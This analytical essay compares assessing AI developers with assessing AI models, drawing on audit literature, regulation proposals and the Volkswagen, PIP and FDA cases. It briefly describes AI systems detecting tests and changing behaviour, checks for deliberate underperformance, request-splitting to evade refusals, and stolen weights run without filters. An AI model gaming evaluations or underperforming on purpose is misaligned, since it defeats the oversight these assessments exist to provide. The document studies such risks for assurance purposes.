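# Assessing the AI Developer or the AI Model: Which Should Judgements of Trustworthiness Target?

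## Models, developers and what an assessment can claim

AI assessment is meant to establish whether people can safely depend on an artificial intelligence product. A model assessment tests how a particular AI program behaves, while a developer assessment examines the record, disclosures, decision-making and working practices of the company that made it. Regulators, insurers, corporate buyers and researchers use both. The results can differ, because a careful company may release a flawed program and a careless one may release a program that has passed every test so far.

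### One product in several versions

Most of the programs at issue are large language models, which generate text and computer code by predicting likely continuations of their input. Training sets a program's weights, the billions of numerical values that largely determine how it responds. Strictly, a model is one fixed version of such a program, so changing the weights produces a different model even if the company sells it under the same name.

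Almost everyone uses a model as part of a system, which also includes a system prompt (standing instructions that the company places ahead of every conversation), filters on inputs and outputs, tools such as web search, and monitoring. The developer is the organisation that trains the model and decides how to test, use and release it. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) also count companies that significantly extend an existing model's abilities as developers, but exclude firms that only build products on someone else's model.

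An AI system can get worse while its underlying model stays the same, as happened with Claude Code, a programming assistant from the American company Anthropic. In the spring of 2026, users complained for about six weeks that it had got worse, though they described different symptoms. Anthropic traced the problems to three changes, detailed by the trade publication LeadDev. On 4 March, the company lowered the assistant's default reasoning effort from high to medium to make it answer faster. On 26 March, a bug began to make it discard its earlier reasoning in the middle of a session. On 16 April, a new line in the system prompt limited it to 25 words between tool calls, the points at which it runs a command or opens a file. Anthropic reported that it fixed the bug on 10 April and, on 20 April, removed the prompt line, which had affected Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. According to InfoQ's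 *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints to Three Overlapping* (2026), the models' weights did not change, nor did the API, the interface through which outside programs send requests to the models directly.

In June Anthropic did the reverse and put one model into two products. Anthropic said at the launch that Claude Fable 5, for general use, and Claude Mythos 5, for a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers, share the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 runs with some of the safeguards lifted. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that certain requests to Fable 5 about hacking, biology or chemistry are answered by a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, instead. The safeguards step in during fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but a tester who wants to know about dangerous knowledge will ask exactly the questions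 that trigger them, and may end up grading Opus 4.8's answers as Fable 5's.

### Three claims in one word

Someone who calls Claude Code trustworthy may be making any of three claims. The first, about behaviour, is that a given version behaved acceptably under stated conditions. The second, about continuity, is that the product will go on behaving acceptably in daily use. The third, about correction, is that Anthropic will notice failures, disclose them and fix them. There can be excellent evidence for the first claim and hardly any for the third.

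Tests give direct evidence of a model's behaviour, and they best support narrow claims, such as that this version, with this system prompt and these tools, gave acceptable answers to these tasks at this rate. Wider claims are harder to support. Mökander, Schuett and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing large language models*, give the example of TruthfulQA, which scores truthfulness as a percentage on 817 questions from 38 fields, including healthcare and politics. They point out that even a strong score does not imply that the model will be truthful in a specialised field. The general problem is construct validity, meaning whether a measure captures what it is supposed to measure. Still, evidence about the company cannot replace tests. Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the AI Trust Gap*, stress that a record of the steps a developer took does not show what those steps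 produced.

Continuity requires that the tested configuration match the one customers use and that somebody watch for changes. Brundage and colleagues use the term "configuration drift" for changes around a model that make an earlier result out of date, such as a relaxed filter, a new tool or a different rule for routing requests between models. They warn that an accurate finding can become misleading within days or weeks, and they want every audit conclusion to state the conditions under which it holds and to lapse when those conditions fail. In the Claude Code case, an evaluation from 3 March could still have been accurate about the weights on 5 March while describing a product that customers no longer had.

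Anthropic acknowledged that repeated testing could not be relied on at first, because neither its evaluations nor its employees' own use of the product initially reproduced the faults. Each change reached a different share of users on a different schedule, so the complaints looked much like ordinary variation in user feedback. Confidence that a product still behaves as it did when tested therefore depends partly on facts that testing the model cannot reveal, such as who approves changes to the system prompt, who reads the complaints, and how quickly the company can undo a change.

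Correction depends almost entirely on such facts. Here the Claude Code episode counts somewhat in Anthropic's favour. The company investigated, published an account that included its own failure to reproduce the problem, and reset customers' usage limits. But users raised the alarm, the last repair came well over a month after the first reports, and the account is the company's own. Paying customers could also notice these faults directly. A failure visible only to insiders would be a much harder test of a company's willingness to disclose, since, as Papakonstantinou and colleagues observe, a firm that documents its weaknesses gives regulators, plaintiffs and competitors a guide to them.

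Tests can help an assessor judge how well a developer corrects failures, if the assessor also watches what happens afterwards. Mökander and colleagues recall a study in which commercial programs that classify people's gender from photographs did worse on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. The vendors quickly improved their programs once the findings were published, which suggests that the gap came from poor risk management rather than a deep technical barrier. The speed of the repair was therefore evidence about the companies. Such evidence can also become outdated, because a company can lose some of its capacity to notice failures even if its models don't change. Papakonstantinou and colleagues note that Meta disbanded its Responsible AI team, that Microsoft eliminated its Ethics & Society division and that OpenAI repeatedly reorganised its safety functions.

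How much good procedures improve the product is uncertain. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, built an assessment method that examines both the process of making a system and its results, because each gives "complementary but incomplete signals". They treat the claim that better processes cause better results as a widely accepted premise rather than trying to prove it, and say that testing it properly would need long studies across many fields. An assessor who infers that a product is safe because the company is well run is therefore relying on a reasonable presumption of unknown strength.

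### Who looks, and what they promise

Assessments reach the public under several names, and the names promise different things.

| Form | Who does the work | What they can see | What they promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | The developer's staff or outside testers | Usually the answers of a model or system; sometimes its internal workings | A result for one version under the conditions of the test |
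| Audit | An independent examiner | Non-public records, systems and staff, as far as the terms of access allow | A reasoned opinion on whether stated claims are accurate or practice meets set criteria |
| Certification | An outside body with recognised authority | Whatever its standard requires | A formal statement that a product or organisation meets that standard |
| Published rating | Typically a research or advocacy group | Mostly public documents and products open to anyone | A score or ranking by the rater's own criteria |

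Writers use these terms more loosely than the table defines them. Brundage and colleagues apply "evaluation" to measurements of an organisation as well as of a model. Mökander and colleagues apply "audit" to an organisation, a process or a piece of software. Kim and colleagues reserve "audit" for an examination of results, usually after release, and prefer "assurance" for work that also looks at process. A buyer who receives an "audit report" therefore learns little from the title and has to find out what the auditors had access to and who paid them.

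Assessments vary most in how much access the evaluator has. Brundage and colleagues surveyed practice up to December 2025 and found that most outside evaluators had only black-box access, meaning they could send questions to a model and read the answers, as any customer can. They propose sorting audits into levels of assurance, so that readers can tell how much the auditor took on the company's word. They also warn of an expectations gap like the one in financial auditing, where the public tends to believe that a clean audit guarantees there was no fraud, while the auditor has agreed to something much more limited.

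Mökander and colleagues list two things that certification needs and an audit can do without: a standard that exists before the examination begins, and institutions that protect the integrity of the process. Papakonstantinou and colleagues, who advocate certification for AI, compare it with the car trade. Car buyers rely on standards, tests and production certificates rather than the dealer's word about safety, and somebody tracks incidents once the car is on the road. The comparison also shows how much must be in place before certification can work. A certificate based on a weak standard, or issued for a system that has since changed, would reassure people without giving them reliable information about the system.

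### Trust and reliance

Some philosophers think the phrase "trustworthy AI" is a mistake. *In AI We Trust* (Ryan, 2020) criticises the European Commission's expert group on AI, which had named three objects of trust: the technology itself, the designers and organisations behind it, and the wider social and technical systems around it. Ryan objects to trust in the technology, but not to trust in people and organisations.

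Ryan's argument begins with what trust between people involves. If Anna trusts Ben to keep a secret, she is confident that he will, she believes he is able to, and she is vulnerable if he does not. All of this could also be true if she were depending on software. But Ben can also betray her, and Anna supposes that he will keep the secret out of goodwill or because he accepts an obligation to her. Passengers are disappointed when a lift breaks down, but it would be odd for them to feel betrayed. In Ryan's view, AI has no feelings that could move it and cannot bear responsibility for what it does, so people can only rely on it, which means predicting what it will do from its past performance. For example, users of the auction site eBay rely on the website and its algorithms to work, but they trust the company to deal with them fairly. Ryan argues that, in practice, calling the software trustworthy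 diverts responsibility from the people who make and use it.

Ryan was writing about narrow AI, built for specific tasks, and set general AI aside as speculative. Today's models are far more general, but that alone does not defeat the argument, which depends on feelings and responsibility rather than the range of tasks a program can do.

Zanotti, Chiffi and Schiaffonati (2024), in *Two Dogmas of Trustworthy AI*, reply that objections of this kind rest on two unwarranted assumptions, one about how trust in AI relates to trust between people and the other about whether talk of trusting AI is literal. They argue that giving up either assumption is enough to make the phrase meaningful. If trust in AI is a separate notion that overlaps with trust between people, it could require more than accuracy without requiring goodwill from a machine. For example, a program that detects skin cancer very well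 in trials that included few patients with dark skin might count as reliable on its scores and still fall short on fairness. If talk of trusting AI is instead figurative, it ascribes no motives to anything.

The disagreement is over whether trust must involve a motive, and an assessor can run the same tests whichever side is right. It matters more for correction, because somebody has to answer for a failure, and using "trust" more loosely does not move that duty from the developer to the model. One of Ryan's examples, taken from the philosopher Potter, also complicates the division between reliable machines and trustworthy makers. A sexist employer treats his female staff well only because he fears legal sanctions; they can rely on him, but he is not trustworthy. By that standard, a company that reports its failures only because the law would fine it for silence is reliable but not trustworthy.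 Many assessors would probably settle for reliance, since an outsider can check a penalty far more easily than a motive.

### An audit in three layers

Mökander and colleagues made an early attempt to avoid choosing between model and developer. Their 2023 scheme has three audits, and each supplies material to the others.

A governance audit examines the developer. Auditors review whether its management structures and quality controls can catch the risks of language models, compile a chronological set of documents on the model's development, and map who is responsible for what. This requires the deepest access, to premises, documents, staff and training data. A model audit takes place after initial training and before anyone adapts the model to a particular use. It covers at least performance, robustness to unexpected or hostile input, truthfulness, and how hard it is to extract training data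 from the model. Auditors need access to the model and its training data but not to the company's internal processes. An application audit examines a finished product. Auditors first check whether its purpose is lawful and fits the developer's intended uses for the model, then assess its effects on people before launch and continuously afterwards. Ordinary outside access is often enough for this.

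Much of the scheme's value comes from the links between the audits. Model auditors document the model's limitations, and application auditors check whether the product's designers took those limitations into account. Logs from real use go back to the developer, which should use them to redesign the model and revise its model card, the developer's published report on the model's uses, limits and test results. Governance auditors check that the developer has a working channel for this feedback.

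The scheme separates the questions well when applied to Claude Code. A model audit would have found nothing wrong, because the weights never changed. A governance audit could have examined who approved the cut in reasoning effort and how complaints reached the engineers. Only continuous auditing of the application could have directly caught the decline as it happened, and even that might have failed, since the company's own evaluations missed it at first. Yet Mökander and colleagues would make governance and model audits obligatory and use application audits more selectively. For a product that changes every few weeks, that means the least auditing at the level where this failure occurred.

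They acknowledge other gaps. They want auditors who are independent of the company but work closely with it, and they accept that people may reasonably doubt the auditors' independence. They leave open who should do the work, with candidates that range from private firms paid by the developer to a government agency or an international body. Practice has changed slowly since then. At the end of 2025, Brundage and colleagues found that outside assessments were still one-off snapshots, mostly of technical systems and often of the model alone. Companies frequently updated their systems without giving outsiders the access needed to reassess them. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose making the company as a whole the main object of an audit.

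## Choosing whether to assess the model or the developer

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that American regulation of frontier AI, the most capable systems at any given time, should start with the company. They estimate that only five to ten American firms build such systems. They would apply the law to those firms because of their size and spending, and many of the rules would cover how the firms work. Although the proposal is about regulation, it rests on a view of where the risks come from, which also matters to an assessor with limited time who has to decide what to examine first.

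### Risks that a model test would miss

Some of the dangers that worry Ball and Ramakrishnan come from how a developer operates, not from the properties of a model. A developer might discover a valuable training method and guard it so badly that a foreign government steals it and trains powerful models of its own. It might fail to properly check a new employee, who then sabotages the systems that keep its work safe. Its managers might quietly abolish the internal safeguards against theft and sabotage. Tests of the company's public models could give the same results before and after any of these events.

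Other dangers come from using several models together. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a developer with two models. One is a very capable agent (a system that carries out long tasks on its own) that lacks dangerous knowledge about biological weapons. The other is much weaker but has some of that knowledge. An assessor who tested each one separately might reasonably pass both, yet together they could supply both the skill and the information. When a developer uses a model privately, for example to trade on financial markets, the risk also depends partly on the staff, strategies and other software involved.

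Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains*, collect evidence that much of a product's ability can come from outside the model. One source is extra computing time for each question. With one such technique, the small model Qwen3-4B performed about as well as larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini. Another source is the surrounding software. Google's Big Sleep gives a language model a code browser and a debugger, and was the first agent of its kind to find a zero-day, a security flaw unknown to the people who need to fix it. Access to secret information, such as a government's list of undisclosed flaws, could also increase a product's ability. Tests before release can therefore underestimate what the same weights will do later.

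Goemans and colleagues consider the objection that the model may still be the best place to intervene, since Big Sleep and many other impressive demonstrations used models at or near the frontier. They reply that as cheaper models improve, more people can reach dangerous results even if the best models stay ahead. Although most of them work at a developer, Google DeepMind, they call developer oversight a foundational layer that needs more targeted measures on top, partly because responsibility is often spread across many organisations.

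### Banks and drugs

Ball and Ramakrishnan write that there is "no such thing as a safe model per se" and argue that AI resembles banking more than drug manufacturing. In most circumstances, a drug that has left the factory cannot become riskier because of something the manufacturer does later, and drug development changes little from year to year, so regulators can approve drugs one at a time. A bank provides its services continuously, and a failure in its procedures can make a safe product dangerous overnight, so American regulators focus much of their attention on the bank itself. Ball and Ramakrishnan see AI as similar because a widely used system constantly faces new kinds of attack and someone has to keep monitoring it.

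The banking argument works best for models that people reach through the developer's own service. Claude Code fits well because it got worse through Anthropic's own changes. The argument works poorly for open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download, because the developer cannot update or recall the copies. Such a model is closer to a drug that has already shipped, except that customers can also alter it.

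Assessing the developer also avoids having to decide what counts as a new model. Developers retrain existing models, combine them and put new software around them, and a rule that required a full report after every small change would be unworkable. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that developers report at regular intervals on any major new ability or dangerous tendency in anything they are training, storing or running, and report big decisions in between. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) instead defines a model narrowly, as only its trained parameters and their architecture. This definition makes it clear what a tester has tested, but it does not settle how large a change should call for a new test.

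Ball and Ramakrishnan also warn that if discovering a dangerous property brought new legal duties, developers would have a reason not to look for one. An assessor who marks a company down for every bad result it publishes creates a similar incentive.

### Judging a company by one part

Brundage and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from the auditor's perspective, though not quite independently, since Ball and Ramakrishnan are among the paper's many authors. They worry that an auditor can be right about the thing examined but wrong about the company. They call this an abstraction error and describe three ways to make it besides configuration drift.

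**Testing only the best-behaved product.** A developer has many models and systems, including research models, partner previews, customer-specific versions, and internal tools with broader permissions than the public product. Suppose an auditor finds that a company's public chatbot reliably refuses to help with hacking. The company's engineers may be using a version with fewer filters and permission to change internal code. The auditor's finding is true, but it would mislead a reader who took it as a verdict on the company. The same problem arises in public with Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because a good result for Fable 5's safeguards is little evidence about Mythos 5.

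An assessment can pass parts that are safe separately but unsafe together. A model may refuse to write a program for breaking into a network, yet help with each step when someone splits the job into innocent-looking requests in separate conversations. It may also behave differently inside an agent that uses many tools over a long period. Goemans and colleagues cite a Chinese state-sponsored group that built a complex system around Claude Code for cyber-espionage in autumn 2025. Assessing only the model can also overstate a product's risk, because strong controls can keep that risk low even when the model has worrying tendencies.

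Testing a company's public service does not show how well the company protects its model's weights. The company may protect the service with passwords, usage limits and abuse monitoring, but leave the weights on a poorly guarded internal server. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without the filters or the monitoring. Brundage and colleagues report that at least two frontier companies have already had intellectual property from their AI research stolen.

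These errors matter most to someone judging a whole company. A hospital that wants to know whether one product summarises patient notes accurately can ignore most of the developer's other models. But Brundage and colleagues argue that auditors need to know who produced a document and what incentives the writers had, because this helps them decide how far to trust it. The same argument applies to the hospital. If the developer chose the test, ran it and selected the version, the hospital is relying on the developer's honesty even if it reads only a score.

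### Reasons to start with the product

A wrong dose in a medical answer does the same harm whether a careful company or a careless one built the system. Most users see what a developer's product does but never encounter its committees or policies. A buyer with a defined task can also compare two suppliers most directly by testing their models on that task. Defenders of developer assessment can reply that the test covers only the cases somebody thought to include, so they care how the company handles the rest.

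Reputation is a poor substitute for the test. Papakonstantinou and colleagues apply the economist George Akerlof's idea of a "market for lemons", in which buyers discount every seller's claims because they cannot tell good products from bad. A company that pays for safety teams can look the same from outside as one that only advertises its responsibility. Even professional investors struggle to tell them apart. Papakonstantinou and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of 56 venture-capital practitioners in which 73% agreed that companies with stronger responsible-AI practices were more likely to succeed financially, while only 14% rated their own ability to assess the risks as good. The survey is small, but it suggests that a good reputation among investors is weak evidence about a company's practices, let alone its products.

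Some developers also give an assessor little to examine. A small team may have no safety committee or written policy, and an anonymous one may have nobody to interview, but either can release a model for others to download. Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal deliberately excludes small developers, to spare start-ups the cost and save regulators' time for the largest firms. They accept that this could become a serious gap if dangerous abilities spread, so that models well behind the frontier could help many people make biological weapons. They admit that "we do not have any very good answer" to how such models should be regulated. They still think the largest developers would need special rules even then, which is plausible but does not help someone who has to judge a model from an unknown source.

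Open weights cause a related difficulty, because the developer cannot control copies that other people have downloaded. If the company reforms its management, loses its safety staff or goes bankrupt, those copies stay the same. The developer's record can still show how carefully it tested the model before release. After release, an assessor learns more from testing the weights than from studying the developer, preferably with the tools and extra computing time that other people are likely to add.

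Assessing developers can also harm competition. Goemans and colleagues warn that licences and entry requirements for companies may favour established firms, and that oversight of organisations can turn into box-ticking. Ball and Ramakrishnan propose setting the threshold high enough to exempt small companies. That may work in a statute, but it does not help a start-up whose customers all ask for an audited safety programme before they will buy, since a large rival can spread the cost of the audit over far more sales. A product test on the customer's own task would give the start-up a fairer chance.

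Ball and Ramakrishnan also expect some large firms to try to stay below the threshold by splitting their spending among several legal entities. They argue that courts and regulators have dealt with such tricks before, for instance through rules that treat businesses under common control as one, and that an attempt would be obvious with so few firms at the frontier. The same trick could mislead a private assessor, who may audit a well-run subsidiary while another part of the group trains the models.

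### Certifying results

Papakonstantinou and colleagues think neither model tests nor company procedures are enough, and want independent bodies to certify real-world outcomes. They distinguish responsible AI, which concerns a company's internal process, from trustworthy AI, which concerns effects that outsiders can verify. They compared ten existing instruments, including laws, management standards, technical benchmarks and consumer labels, and found that none required evidence that a system benefits the people it serves. A company could satisfy ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, along with the European Union's requirements for high-risk systems and the main American risk framework, and still sell a product with no measurable benefit.

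This argument against relying on good process gives little support for relying on benchmark scores instead. Papakonstantinou and colleagues classify scores and refusal rates as outputs, which describe a model in controlled settings. Outcomes are what happens to people over time once the system is part of their work or lives. A program might answer medical questions well in a test and still fail to improve care, perhaps because doctors are too busy to read its answers. Assessments should therefore target the system in use, with its interface, its users and the organisation around it.

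Their certificate would have several tiers. The lowest would use evidence that many developers already produce, such as test results, monitoring logs and incident records, which an outside body would check and put into comparable form. Each higher tier would require stronger evidence of benefit. They borrow the idea of graded evidence from medicine, where a randomised trial counts for more than an expert's opinion, and the idea of partial credit from LEED, a rating system for green buildings with four levels. They also draw on SOC 2, an audit of how well service companies protect customer data, which shows that a voluntary scheme can become nearly compulsory once business customers insist on it.

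They answer three objections to certification. The first is that companies lack the means to measure outcomes. They reply that the lowest tier needs no new measurements. The second is that regulation would be better. They reply that certification can operate while the law catches up, and they point to a Connecticut law of June 2026 that sets up a pilot programme for independent verification organisations. The third is that buyers may care more about price and convenience than about a certificate. They reply that procurement rules, insurers and investors should take certification into account.

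The first reply is the weakest because it covers only the tier that requires the least evidence of outcomes. Papakonstantinou and colleagues themselves say that no mature, widely adopted measure of benefit exists. A good study of whether a product helps patients could also take a year, during which the developer may replace the model several times. The result would then describe a series of versions, and anyone who applied it to the next one would be relying on the developer to keep up its standards. The approach hardly works for rare disasters, such as a stolen model or a biological attack, because evidence about outcomes is available only after the harm.

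### Volkswagen: the car passed and the company cheated

Older industries have faced the same choice. In the United States, every new car needs a certificate of conformity from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), and manufacturers must certify that their cars meet federal emission standards, according to the California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed the official tests for years while exceeding emission limits on the road.

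According to the US Justice Department's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*, Volkswagen engineers began designing a diesel engine in 2006 to meet stricter American limits on nitrogen oxides, a group of harmful pollutants. When they realised that they could not meet the limits and still attract enough buyers, they used software to cheat the official test. The test runs a car through a standard, published pattern of driving on a dynamometer, a machine with rollers that let the wheels turn while the car stands still. The software recognised this pattern and switched the emission controls fully on. In normal driving it reduced them, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount. According to the EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, the fraud involved about 590,000 cars from model years 2009 to 2016.

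The test result was accurate for a car on rollers but not for one on the road, because people at the company had made sure that the car would behave differently there. According to the charging documents and statement of facts, engineers explained the software to managers in 2012, and the managers encouraged them to keep hiding it. Later the company updated the software to make the cars better at recognising a test, and told regulators and customers that the update was an improvement.

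The Volkswagen fraud came to light because a better test of the cars exposed what the official test had missed, so the case does not clearly favour developer assessment. In March 2014 researchers at West Virginia University published on-road emissions measurements that differed greatly from the official test results. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-governmental organisation, had commissioned the work. Volkswagen employees then gave regulators misleading explanations for more than 18 months, while the regulators asked increasingly specific questions and tested the cars themselves. The company admitted the truth in September 2015. An auditor with access to the engineers might have found out earlier, but people who were willing to lie to regulators might have lied to an auditor too.

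The authorities targeted both the company and its cars. Volkswagen agreed to pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty and $1.5 billion in civil settlements, to accept an independent monitor for at least three years, and to reform its corporate governance. It also had to test cars in use with the type of portable equipment that had revealed its cheating. Within a week of its first formal notice, the EPA announced that it would start screening cars for such software. As Agence Europe reported in *Court says tampering with vehicle emission control systems is illegal*, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in December 2020 that a device which improves a diesel car's emission controls during approval tests is illegal, and that protecting the engine from ageing or clogging does not justify it.

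The lesson for AI is to vary the tests, keep some secret and repeat them under the conditions of ordinary use. The parallel is limited, though, because Volkswagen's engineers wrote their software to cheat. Papakonstantinou and colleagues warn that capable AI systems are increasingly able to detect tests and adjust their behaviour, so an honest developer could get a misleading result without anyone intending it. It would then help to know whether the developer had looked for the problem and what it found, which is a question about its working practices more than its character.

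### PIP: the audit passed and the implant was fraudulent

Assessors examined the French breast implant manufacturer Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) but missed a fault in its product. Medical devices sold in the European Union need a CE mark, and for breast implants a private organisation known as a notified body had to take part in the assessment. PIP's silicone implants received the mark in 2000 through the German firm TÜV Rheinland, according to *Poly Implant Prostheses (PIP) Breast Implants*, an interim report by a UK government expert group. PIP had appointed TÜV Rheinland to audit its quality system, according to Brick Court Chambers' *Comfort for notified body in breast implant case* (2017). In 2010 the French authorities established that PIP had been filling implants with industrial silicone that did not meet quality standards. By then about 40,000 women in the UK alone had received PIP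 implants.

Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient, had her implants removed and sued TÜV Rheinland because PIP had become insolvent. She argued that the auditor would have discovered the fraud if it had made unannounced visits, tested the product and reviewed the company's business records properly. In *Judgment in Case C-219/15* (2017), the Court of Justice of the European Union found that a notified body had no general obligation to carry out unannounced inspections or to examine devices, as Scottish Legal News reported in *Quality auditors of medical devices under no general obligation to ensure conformity*. According to the National Law Review's *Liability Spotlight now on the Notified Bodies*, a French commercial court had held TÜV Rheinland liable in 2013 whether or not PIP had deceived it, while the German courts that had dealt with such cases up to then had found that it was not liable.

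The ruling concerned the auditor's legal duties, and an auditor could have chosen to do more. But someone who saw the CE mark could easily have assumed that an inspector regularly opened an implant and analysed the gel. An audit of an AI developer's procedures can leave a similar gap if it confirms that the company has a sound process for testing models but does not confirm that the model now answering customers went through it.

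*Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) presents US aircraft regulation as one possible pattern for AI. The Federal Aviation Administration certifies an aircraft's design and separately approves the manufacturer to produce copies of it. An assessor could apply this idea by checking that the model's weights and settings in use match those in the test report.

The PIP case also shows that voluntary complaints can fail to reveal a worse product. The interim report counted 478 reports of adverse incidents in the UK, a rate that did not stand out from those of other brands, although cosmetic surgeons began raising concerns in about 2006. The expert group then studied far more data, covering 240,000 implants of different makes and 5,600 removal operations, according to the UK government's *Final expert report on PIP breast implants published*. The group concluded that PIP's implants ruptured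 at twice the rate of others, though the gel was not toxic, as the BBC reported in *PIP implants not toxic*. An outcome certificate for AI would need the same kind of systematic comparison.

### The FDA: approving the software maker first

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) tried a version of developer assessment without being prompted by a scandal. Medical software changes faster than the devices Congress had in mind when it wrote the basic law in 1976, so in 2017 the agency began a pilot programme, Pre-Cert, to test whether it could appraise companies and then ask less about each of their products. According to the FDA Law Blog post *FDA's Pre-Cert Pilot Ends. Will there be a Sequel?*, the FDA would appraise the company's culture and organisation, decide whether a given product needed a review before sale, carry out a shortened review if it did, and track the product's performance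 in real use.

In 2019 an interim review of past applications suggested that a company appraisal could be sufficient to let software onto the market, according to Citeline's *One Small Step For US FDA*, which also quoted doubts about whether the scheme would give certain companies an unfair advantage. The FDA was more cautious in its final report, *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (2022). It concluded that company appraisals could not replace specific reviews of clinical performance and cybersecurity for all moderate-risk devices, and that such reviews were particularly valuable for novel and higher-risk devices. Even for low-risk devices, the agency said it needed further work to identify which could rely on a company appraisal alone.

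The appraisals were still useful. Information about how a company develops software applied to several of its products, so the FDA saw a way to avoid asking for it repeatedly. The agency learned more from data on how well the processes worked over time than from the written procedures. It gathered 250 possible indicators and measures and sorted them into nine categories, including complaints, defects, security and rollbacks (withdrawing an update and returning to the earlier version). Someone assessing AI could ask for much the same figures.

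The FDA also found that product reviewers who had not taken part in a company's appraisal could work with either a very short or a detailed account of it. A brief statement that the company had been approved was enough if nobody expected them to look further, while a detailed report let them study the findings in the context of the product. Medium-length summaries were the least useful and raised more questions than they answered. A one-page summary of a developer for a purchasing committee may have the same problem.

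The pilot does not settle whether to assess the model or the developer. Only nine companies took part, because an American law on paperwork requires special approval before an agency collects the same information from ten or more. They were volunteers, few of their products were available for the trial, and the FDA could not demand information beyond what existing law required. The FDA had also chosen not to set the criteria for the first appraisals in advance, which left the results too vague to support decisions. It ended the pilot because the approach was impractical under its legal powers, but it still wanted new legislation that would let company appraisals reduce the number of product reviews. Even so, the pilot is closer to a direct test of the choice than the two frauds are, and after it the FDA wanted shorter product reviews that still focused on clinical performance and cybersecurity.

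### Matching the target to the claim

An assessor can start with the claim that somebody wants to rely on and ask where evidence would appear if that claim were false. It is better to begin by testing the model if the evidence would appear in its behaviour, and by assessing the developer if the evidence would be in records that only insiders hold.

| Claim at issue | Better target | Where a failure would appear |
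|---|---|---|
| This version does our task accurately | The system, set up as our staff use it | In its answers |
| Updates will not make it worse | The developer, with repeated tests of the system | In how the company approves, checks and reverses changes |
| The product in use is the one that passed the test | Both | In a mismatch between the test report and the version running now |
| This open-weight model is safe to download | The model, with tools that others may add | In what the copies can do, whatever happens to the company |
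| Thieves cannot easily take the weights | The developer | In its internal security |
| The company has no riskier system in private use | The developer | In its internal tools and records of who uses them |
| The product benefits the people it serves | The system in real use, over time | In a comparison with people who use something else |

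## Testing a model and knowing when the result stops holding

Suppose a hospital wants a language model to summarise patient notes, and its greatest fear is a summary that leaves out a drug allergy. Someone has to choose the version and settings to test, define a failure, set a pass mark, decide how many notes to try, and say which later changes would invalidate the result. A mistake at any of these steps can leave the hospital with a precise figure that doesn't measure the risk it cares about.

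### Fixing the version and settings

Developers save many snapshots of a model during training, and the one they give testers may differ from the one they release. METR (2026), a non-profit organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, recorded its observations about an early snapshot of Claude Mythos 5.2 on 23 September, and the model came out on 9 November. METR's findings may well hold for the released model, but that depends on what Anthropic changed in between.

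One document can also report results from different versions of a model. Most results in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 come from the final snapshot with its safeguards. But to check whether the model was underperforming on purpose, Anthropic used a version without safeguards for some chemical and biological tests, the final model for hacking tests, and a near-final snapshot for AI research tasks.

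A test result can also depend on the model's settings. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested Opus 5 before its release and listed the settings it used, including the reasoning effort and the degree of randomness in the answers. It ran the model without external safety filters. These details help others repeat the test, and they show that AISI tested the model rather than the product.

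Filters can make a product behave worse than the model inside it. Opus 5, like Fable 5, hands some flagged requests to the older Opus 4.8. Anthropic found that the complete system scored worse on several measures because Opus 4.8 is somewhat less well behaved. The company still considers the complete system safer because the older model is less capable of giving dangerous help. A product can also behave better than its model. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, the model refused malicious requests less often than the other models when tested as an agent, but those tests left out the extra safeguards that Anthropic uses in production.

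The hospital should test the complete system through the kind of account its staff will use, but someone worried about stolen weights should test the model without filters.

### Defining a failure before the test

The hospital should define each failure specifically enough that two doctors can check for it separately and usually agree, such as "the summary leaves out an allergy that the notes record" rather than "the summary is unsafe". It should also set its pass mark in advance, perhaps by measuring how often its own doctors leave out allergies, because almost any score can look acceptable once people want to buy the product.

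A single score can mix two qualities. In one of Anthropic's tests, a model receives confusing evidence about a computer fault and has to decide whether to take a machine out of service. The right answer is always to leave the machine alone, so a hesitant model can do well without investigating properly. Anthropic thinks this is why Opus 4.7 beat the newer Mythos 5. Adding cases where the machine is faulty would distinguish thorough models from hesitant ones. The hospital has a similar problem, because a model that listed every drug as a possible allergy would never miss a real one.

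Some tests have no meaningful pass mark. In Anthropic's automated behavioural audit, one model probes another in about 3,200 simulated sessions, and a third model scores the results. Anthropic warns that the absolute scores depend on the mix of scenarios and are mainly useful for comparing models. A buyer can learn from the audit that Opus 5 did better than Opus 4.8 on most measures, but not whether either model is good enough.

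Assessors should also state what they are leaving out. METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 to judge whether using the model would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so while Anthropic was developing the model. METR said it was not checking compliance with Anthropic's own risk thresholds or assessing the model's alignment, meaning how far its behaviour matches its developer's intentions.

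### Drawing out the model's full ability

The hospital should test the model under ordinary conditions to learn how often it leaves out allergies. An assessor who wants to know whether a model could help someone build a weapon needs to find the most it can do. A low score on this second kind of test may only mean that the model refused, or that the tester gave it poor instructions, too few tools or too little computing time. Testers therefore look for the best available setup and often ask for a version that does not refuse. They may need the developer's help with both.

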